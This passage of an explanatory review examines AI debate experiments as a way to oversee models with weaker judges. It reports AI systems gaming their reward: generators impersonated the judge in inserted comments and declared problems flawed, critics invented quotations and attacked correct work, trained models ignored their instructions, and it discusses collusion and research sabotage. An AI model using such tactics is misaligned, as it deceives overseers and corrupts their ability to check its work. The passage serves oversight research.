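3. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads all of this and votes on whether the final answer is correct. It votes eight times.
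4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
5. Training makes the better-rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. Generator and critic share one set of parameters, so both roles shape the same model. The judge never changes.

The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure progress, not for training. The judge by itself could solve 66.7 per cent of the problems kept out of training. The generator started slightly below that score and soon exceeded it.

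Earlier experiments mostly measured how often the judge was right. Here the main measure is how often the generator is right, because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training. The baseline is the same procedure without the critic, much like open consultancy. In a third condition, the reward comes from the answer key, which gives a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

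| Source of the generator's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the figures are 72.63, 74.74 and 77.30. Adding the critic therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45 per cent

of the accuracy lost by replacing the answer key with a weak judge.

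The 45 per cent is a rough estimate. The researchers trained a model with the answer key only once, and the range they give for its accuracy starts at 75.9 per cent. If the upper limit on accuracy were really that low, the critic would have recovered about 66 per cent of the loss. They also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge makes their results look more certain than they are.

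Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the generator's reward kept rising, whereas with a critic it levelled off near its peak. Someone training a model on questions without an answer key would see only the reward, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Keeping accuracy steady therefore matters more to them than the 2-point difference at the peak.

### How the judge held up

To see whether the generator was exploiting the judge, the researchers tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well a judge separates right solutions from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who does no better than chance. If a judge accepts A right solutions and B wrong ones, and rejects C right solutions and D wrong ones, then

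MCC = (A × D − B × C) ÷ √((A + B)(A + C)(D + B)(D + C))

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right. A judge who accepts 70 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones has an MCC of 0.73. If the generator then learns to make wrong solutions look convincing, the judge might accept 74 right ones and 20 wrong ones. Accuracy would fall only from 90 to 79 per cent, but the MCC would drop to 0.34.

Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. The generator learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in comments inserted into its solutions. About 90 per cent of solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The generator also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.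 The generator did not impersonate the judge or an opponent, though it still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

Training also overrode the debaters' instructions. The researchers told the critic either to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, or to make the strongest case it could against the solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, whichever instructions it had. The researchers also tried telling the generator to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, and sometimes revealed this to the judge. By the end of training it had learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was about the same as usual.

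This is direct evidence against the fourth premise. A study that only instructed the critic would have found it fairly honest, but training it on the judge's votes made it argue against nearly everything. The generator, however, changed for the better, so studies with instructed debaters can err in either direction. The researchers acknowledge that instructing a model to give wrong answers is a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive people during earlier training might lose the habit much more slowly.

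### Why the critic had to be brief

In preliminary trials without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won almost every debate. The judge tended to mistake longer critiques for stronger ones, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized any that went over, but did not limit the critic's private reasoning. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, but the generator's accuracy held up.

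The researchers think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge during training unless developers restrict them. However, a 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, such as one in the long proof. The right limit also depends on the judge and the task, and the researchers could tell that theirs worked because they had an answer key.

A summary by the same team, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compares the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may even lie, because its only purpose is to make the generator produce answers that survive attack. The team concede that their critics fell short of this ideal. The critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also wrote in capital letters and announced catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. They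 also had the advantage of reading the solution before attacking it, while the generator had to prepare for any possible objection.

Critics bluffed most when the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning in private and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. They routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The extra round that helped this judge was the generator's reply, which was also full of capital letters and accusations. The judge seems to have paid more attention to the mathematics once each side was accusing the other.

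In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to train a critic to tell the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could often tell whether a solution was correct but had trouble persuading the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too hard to change. Either problem would weaken the hope that honesty is the easiest way to win.

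The scoring may have made the honest critic's task unnecessarily hard. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right number. Even when the critic found a real mistake, the judge might still have had to work out the answer alone, whereas a real mistake would be enough for a judge to reject the long proof.

All of these tactics worked on an AI judge. Nobody has trained debaters for thousands of rounds against human judges. People may not be swayed by capital letters, but Liu and colleagues' experiment with manipulative rhetoric showed that they have other weaknesses.

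### A critic that learned to exploit the judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* contrasts its results with a research update from the same year by Wells, Velja, Feng and Pfau, who trained a generator and a critic in much the same way, also on maths problems. With a weak judge, the generator's accuracy rose higher than it did without a critic, though not as high as with the answer key. But the judge got worse during training, rejecting more and more correct solutions.

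The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, for example by repeating that a proof was incomplete. In a longer version of the contest, where it spoke twice, it learned to agree with the generator the first time and then denounce the solution in its final statement, when the generator could no longer reply. The same kind of pressure also swayed a stronger judge, but more slowly.

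The generator was able to improve under a judge like this because training compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that earn more reward. Suppose the judge used to accept 90 per cent of right solutions and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and now accepts only 30 and 10 per cent. It rejects far more right solutions, but they still earn more reward on average, three times as much as wrong ones. Training fails when the judge's votes no longer depend on whether the solution is right, which is presumably close to what happened in the Google DeepMind trials without a word limit.

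The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why one judge held up and the other did not:

| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | hard for the model at the start | mostly within its ability at the start |
| Private reasoning | long | at most 768 tokens (word fragments) |
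| Critique | at most 50 to 150 words | up to several hundred words |

The Google DeepMind researchers emphasise the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems they used, so they seem to have limited its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, and can earn more reward only by attacking correct work. That explanation is plausible, but the length of the critiques may matter at least as much, since Google DeepMind's own critic dominated the contest when its critiques had no length limit. Speaking last cannot explain the difference, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment.

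Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so the cause is uncertain. Wells and colleagues' evidence is also thin, because their main results come from a single training run for each condition and they put more work into the debate instructions than into those for the comparison without a critic. The gain in accuracy is therefore less certain than the exploitation, which they could see by reading the debates and which Google DeepMind also found when its critic was unrestricted.

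### Whether the critic needs training

Training runs are expensive, so some researchers look for cheaper ways to predict their effects. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, by Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), imitates training by selecting from many sampled outputs. For each question, a model writes 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scores every combination. The researchers then work out what would happen if the generator submitted the best-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions and the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques.

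If the pool contains N solutions, ranked from 1 for the worst to N for the best, the chance of submitting the one ranked k is

(k ÷ N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

If 10 draws are made from 50 equally likely solutions and the judge picks among them, the judge's favourite has an 18 per cent chance of being selected, compared with 2 per cent for a single draw. If the judge's favourites are often wrong, accuracy falls as the number of draws rises, much as it does when debaters learn through training to exploit a judge.

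The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater on 28 questions: programming problems, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic made the generator more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this, and adding a reply helped further. On the formal proofs, the critic helped but the reply lowered accuracy, and giving the generator more room to think worked better than debate.

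On average, selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary critique from a model told only to attack the solution. A brief follow-up by the researchers suggests that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped much more than choosing the strongest one. If the same were true of training, debate's benefit would come mostly from having a critic rather than from the contest between critic and generator.

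In response to one published critique, the judge correctly rejected a program but did not notice that the critic's own figure was wrong. The program used a formula to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a network. For three points in a row, starting in the middle, the formula gave 6. The critic claimed that the right answer was 4, and the judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct fell to zero. The right answer is 5: one step to reach an end, one step back, and three more on average to reach the other end. In most of the experiments, the judge had to answer in one word without reasoning first.

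Google DeepMind's results suggest, by contrast, that the critic does need training. In preliminary trials, a critic that stayed fixed while the generator trained did no better than having no critic, and the researchers concluded that the two must train together. Both studies may be right. Arcadia Alignment's method chooses among solutions to one question at a time, so the generator learns nothing about the critic that it could use on the next question. But a generator in training is paired with the same critic thousands of times and can learn what the critic misses.

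When the Google DeepMind researchers trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every problem, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Training can also gradually build up a tactic that the model never used at first, which selection cannot find. Arcadia Alignment therefore treats success in its experiments as necessary but not sufficient for a debate format to work in training.

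Neither method has been tested on obfuscated arguments, which would require problems that the debaters themselves cannot check. Both also depend on the debaters trying to win. The Google DeepMind team point out that two copies of an already misaligned model could cooperate to fool the judge, with the critic keeping quiet about the generator's mistakes. They expect training to prevent this if it begins before the model is inclined to collude, since a critic that keeps quiet gets less reward than one that speaks up. Their experiments did not test this, because they began with models that had no known reason to collude.

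## What one case study can and cannot establish

A single debate experiment can support some claims much better than others. Consider the finding by Michael and colleagues that judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates between people and 74 per cent with a lone consultant. Someone could cite it in support of any of these four claims:

1. *Debate can help somewhere.* One sound experiment is enough, if the comparison was fair and chance is an unlikely explanation.
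2. *Debate helps on this kind of task*, such as questions about a text the judge can't read. This takes repeated experiments with other texts, debaters and judges, preferably by other research groups.
3. *Debate helps wherever judges can check evidence.* This takes tasks that differ in ways that might matter, such as whether the judge can interpret the evidence and whether she already has an opinion. It also takes an explanation of why debate works that correctly predicts where it will fail.
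4. *Debate makes trained AI honest.* This takes debaters trained to win, and a reason to believe that they would also tell the truth on questions nobody can score.

Khan and colleagues also found that debate had an advantage over consultancy, this time with AI debaters and different judges. Their result strengthens the case that debate helps with hidden texts. A hundred more experiments with stories would make that claim nearly certain but would hardly affect the claim about trained AI.

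### How precise the 84 per cent result is

Michael and colleagues recorded 154 debates and 96 consultancies between people. The percentages in their list of errors fit 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies, so judges were right 130 times out of 154 and 71 times out of 96. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.844 × 0.156 ÷ 154 + 0.740 × 0.260 ÷ 96) ≈ 0.053

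or 5.3 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 0 to 21 points. The data are compatible with almost no advantage for debate and with twice the advantage observed.

This calculation treats the 250 sessions as independent, but only 19 people took part. If some are better judges than others, two sessions with the same judge tend to have the same result, and the second adds less information than a session with someone new. The usual correction multiplies the variance of each group by

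1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of sessions per judge and ρ is the correlation between two sessions with the same judge. On average, each participant judged about eight debates and five consultancies. If ρ is 0.05, the interval widens to between −1 and 22 points.

That correction is somewhat too severe, because many of the same people judged both debates and consultancies, so differences in their skill partly cancel out. Michael and colleagues used a better method, a statistical model that estimates each judge's skill, and still found an advantage for debate (p = 0.0487). Their figures imply that the advantage for a typical judge is between almost nothing and about 26 points. The model does not account for the same people also serving as debaters, or for several debates sharing a story. However, Michael and colleagues found little sign that the story affected the verdicts.

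The result is therefore fair evidence that debate helped in this experiment, but poor evidence of how much it helped. If the true advantage is 10 points, a second experiment of the same size would have only about an even chance of a statistically significant result, so a failure to replicate would be weak evidence against debate. Halving the width of the interval would take about 1,000 sessions. The original 250, along with the GPT-4 sessions, took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

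### What a success can hide

Even a large and certain improvement may not come from the oversight method. In Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching trial, people chatting with a model scored 75 per cent on exam questions, compared with 57 per cent for people alone and at most 66 per cent for the model alone. People seemed to be catching the model's mistakes.

Gabriel Recchia's team reanalysed the conversations in *Confirmation bias* and found that participants who reached the right answer had written fewer messages to the model, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6. Accuracy was highest when they wrote none. This suggests a less encouraging explanation, that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

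Some arithmetic shows how well that strategy could work. Suppose a participant knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the others. Alone, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57 per cent

If she accepts the model's answer whenever she would have guessed, and the model is right on 66 per cent of those questions, she scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.66 ≈ 81 per cent

The model probably does worse than that on questions people find difficult, but deference could still explain the whole improvement to 75 per cent without anyone catching a single mistake. Deference would also fail as oversight when oversight was most needed, because if the model knows everything the participant knows and more, deferring just means believing the model.

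Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most oversight experiments score whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, not whether she found the mistake. They collected long solutions, with errors marked by experts, to problems in fields such as medicine, mathematics and programming. The collection includes arguments that are right that a program is faulty but wrong about which part is at fault. Most experiments would count a judge persuaded by such an argument as a success, although the same argument might have persuaded her to reject a working program.

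### Why a failure can teach more

A run of successes is weak evidence that failures are rare. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment made no mistakes in 36 debates. If each debate had an 8 per cent chance of misleading them, they would still have had a 5 per cent chance of a perfect record, since

0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.05

Even 8 per cent is an optimistic limit, because these two stand out only after the results are known. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 per cent with the same confidence would take about 300 debates without a mistake. The limit would also apply only to debaters like those in the experiment, but training would reward an AI debater for finding the rare argument that works.

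One failure can disprove a general claim, and it is especially informative if researchers understand why it happened. Obfuscated arguments first appeared in debates between people about physics, but they work because neither debater can find the false step. That explanation doesn't depend on physics or on human debaters, which gives us reason to expect the same problem with AI systems on harder questions. The discovery that an AI judge was swayed by capital letters is less general, since a different judge may not be.

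Null results are often harder to interpret than successes or failures. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from debate on questions about stories, but Michael and colleagues found one after changing the rules. Michael and colleagues also got a null result with GPT-4, but that may only be because the model was bad at lying.

A null result counts against debate only if the experimenters show that the dishonest side could mislead a judge when unopposed, that the honest side could find the evidence to rebut it, and that there were enough sessions to detect a worthwhile difference. Otherwise the result may only mean that these debaters, under these rules, did little to help the judge.

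### Random and systematic errors

Two judges with 84 per cent accuracy can have very different effects on training, depending on which questions they get wrong. Suppose each judge decides debates on 100 questions, and each question has one true and one false answer. The first judge makes mistakes at random, so any verdict has a 16 per cent chance of being wrong. The second is always right on 84 of the questions and always wrong on the other 16.

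With the first judge, the true answer wins 84 per cent of the time on every question and the false answer wins 16 per cent of the time. Honesty pays more than five times as well as lying on all 100 questions. With the second judge, honesty always wins on 84 questions and always loses on 16. If training finds the answer that earns the most reward on each question, the results are as follows:

| | Random errors | The same 16 errors |
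|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy before training | 84% | 84% |
| True answers given after training | 100 | 84 |
| False answers given after training | 0 | 16 |
| Share of answers rewarded after training | 84% | 100% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a developer without an answer key would see only the rewards. The second judge accepts everything the trained model says, including 16 falsehoods, so she would appear to be doing better.

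For the same reason, Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training and worry only about systematic ones. Most experiments do not distinguish the two, because they collect one verdict per question, which gives the same accuracy either way. Judging each question twice would reveal the difference. The judge with random errors would be wrong both times on about 2.6 per cent of questions (0.16 × 0.16), and the judge with systematic errors on 16 per cent.

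Michael and colleagues have some data of this kind because they ran more than one debate on some questions. Verdicts on the same question varied about as much as verdicts overall (a variance of 0.15 compared with 0.13). If the question alone had determined whether the judge was right, verdicts on the same question would not have varied. The errors therefore look more like the first judge's than the second's. But the researchers averaged only about one and a half debates per question, and their debaters had not trained for thousands of rounds to find a pattern in the judges' mistakes.

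Trained debaters may also influence which questions the judge answers. In debates that narrow a dispute step by step, the debaters' moves determine the small question she finally decides. Suppose she is wrong on only 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask her. If debaters learn to end half of their debates on questions from that 1 per cent, she will be wrong half the time, even though her judgement has not changed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that a low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore not enough for safety. A test with untrained debaters would measure an error rate close to 1 per cent.

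The post proposes letting Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule a small fraction of the judge's answers. Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many mistakes by the judge. A commenter asked how anyone could measure the judge's error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. One reply was to give some of the questions to teams with more expertise and time, and measure how often they disagree with the judge. This would miss any mistake that the judge and the teams share.

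Expert-marked errors could also help explain why judges usually become less accurate as questions get harder. Recchia and colleagues note that judges may find the debates harder to follow, or that honesty may be losing its advantage, so that both debaters increasingly make misleading arguments. The second problem would be much worse for training. Researchers could tell the two apart by checking whether the debaters' criticisms match the errors experts marked.

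### What a developer would have to show

In Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, the judge's accuracy is only one part of the argument. The hypothetical AI agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. It might work on a question for 12 hours, send back something like a research paper, and then have its environment reset. The developer has to argue that the agent will not sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The table lists the main things the developer would have to show, with an assessment of how far a test bed could help.

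| What the developer must show | Can a test bed address it? |
|---|---|
| People decide the small questions at the end of a debate without much systematic error | Yes, on questions with an answer key |
| An AI model trained to imitate those people decides as they would | Partly: it can compare their verdicts, but a model might misrepresent people on purpose later |
| Honest debaters can defend true answers step by step, and liars cannot do the same for false ones | Partly: it can find exceptions |
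| No debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find | Partly: it can reveal such arguments, but ruling them out takes a proof |
| Small errors in the judgments do not overturn the conclusion | Partly: it can measure this on sample tasks |
| Training has continued until neither debater could gain by changing strategy | Partly: it can show that progress has stopped, but not that no better strategy exists |
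| Neither debater held back a winning strategy during training | Partly: it can try out detection methods on models trained to hold back |
| The agent remains honest while in use | No: this depends on continuing the training during use |
| The remaining mistakes cannot add up to serious harm | No: this depends on what the agent is able to do |

Only the first item gets a clear yes, and Buhl and colleagues have reservations even about that one. Judges who do well in mathematics may do worse in subjects without an answer key, and nobody knows how low the systematic error needs to be. The researchers also note that most earlier experiments used QuALITY and simple debates with few levels of argument.

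The last item shows why the developer needs more than an accurate judge. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent will use every mistake left after training for sabotage. They compare the number of bad actions the agent could take with the number that sabotage would require. Suppose one run involves 500 actions and successful sabotage takes at least 20 bad ones. An agent that errs 1 per cent of the time would take about 5 bad actions per run, which is probably safe. An agent that errs 16 per cent of the time would take about 80.

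The developer cannot tell from the judge's accuracy which of these figures to expect. Both judges in the example were 84 per cent accurate, but one produced a model that was never wrong and the other a model that was wrong 16 per cent of the time.

The developer would also have to keep the agent away from decisions where a single mistake could be disastrous. The sketch covers only what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes settings, where further training can correct an error before much harm is done. They say the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for those settings.

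### Test conditions and ordinary use

Most people who use AI models today question one model about one answer instead of watching a debate, as Zhang and colleagues observe. Unlike the typical consultant in an experiment, that model is right more than half the time, and its users know this.

*Confirmation bias* includes an experiment closer to this situation. Its 106 participants, all British freelancers, each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and knew that these answers were usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up to check its answer.

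Participants were right 73 per cent of the time with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. The experiment had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an 8-point improvement, so its null result is more informative than most, at least about this kind of help.

Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as a sign that it was right. Experts thought only 39 per cent of the suggestions for questions GPT-4 got wrong would have led a non-expert towards the correct answer.

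A good opponent might have supplied the contradiction that these participants failed to find. An earlier experiment by the same team is only weak evidence for this, because it showed people one argument for each answer and no replies. People who chatted with a model were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who also saw the two arguments were right 73 per cent. The model alone scored 75 per cent.

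Recchia's team knew of no published test in which any oversight method had helped human judges more than open consultancy with a leading model did. It is therefore an open question whether today's users would make fewer mistakes if an opponent argued against their AI model.

### Whether limited studies give false assurance

The best argument for limited studies is that they can reveal a flaw while it is still easy to fix. Because their maths problems had known answers, Google DeepMind's researchers could see that long critiques were ruining the generator's accuracy. A developer training on open research questions might have missed the problem. A perfectly realistic test could not replace these studies, because its questions would have no known answers to check against.

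Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, give the strongest reasons to fear false assurance. They consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on making their successors safe. They argue that this research could be badly misleading even if no agent tried to deceive anyone, because the mistakes that survive human review are the ones people are worst at noticing. In most sciences, later work gradually corrects such mistakes. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error.

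Bowkis and colleagues also explain how studies that are individually correct can add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten experiments support debate, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

Now suppose that all ten experiments assume an access gap can stand in for an ability gap, and that there is a 10 per cent chance this assumption is false. Then there is at least a 10 per cent chance that all ten are misleading about future oversight, however carefully the researchers ran them. Debate experiments have often shared a dataset, a choice between two answers and a guarantee that one of the answers is right, so ten successes are much weaker evidence than ten independent successes would be.

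Bowkis and colleagues still want researchers to run limited studies. Most of the projects they recommend need tasks that are hard to judge but have known answers. They suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, as in sandwiching, and research problems that people solved only after the model's training cutoff. They object to treating success on such tasks as evidence that a method will work on tasks beyond human ability.

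Limited studies seem worth the risk of false assurance, but only for failures that could appear in the study. A debate about a short story can show that judges ignore good objections, but not that debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test better suited to finding hidden mistakes. One team would use an AI agent to plant errors in a collection of research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. The organisers would have a list of the planted errors, so they could see which kinds escaped detection. They would still learn nothing about kinds of error that neither the first team nor its agent thought to plant.
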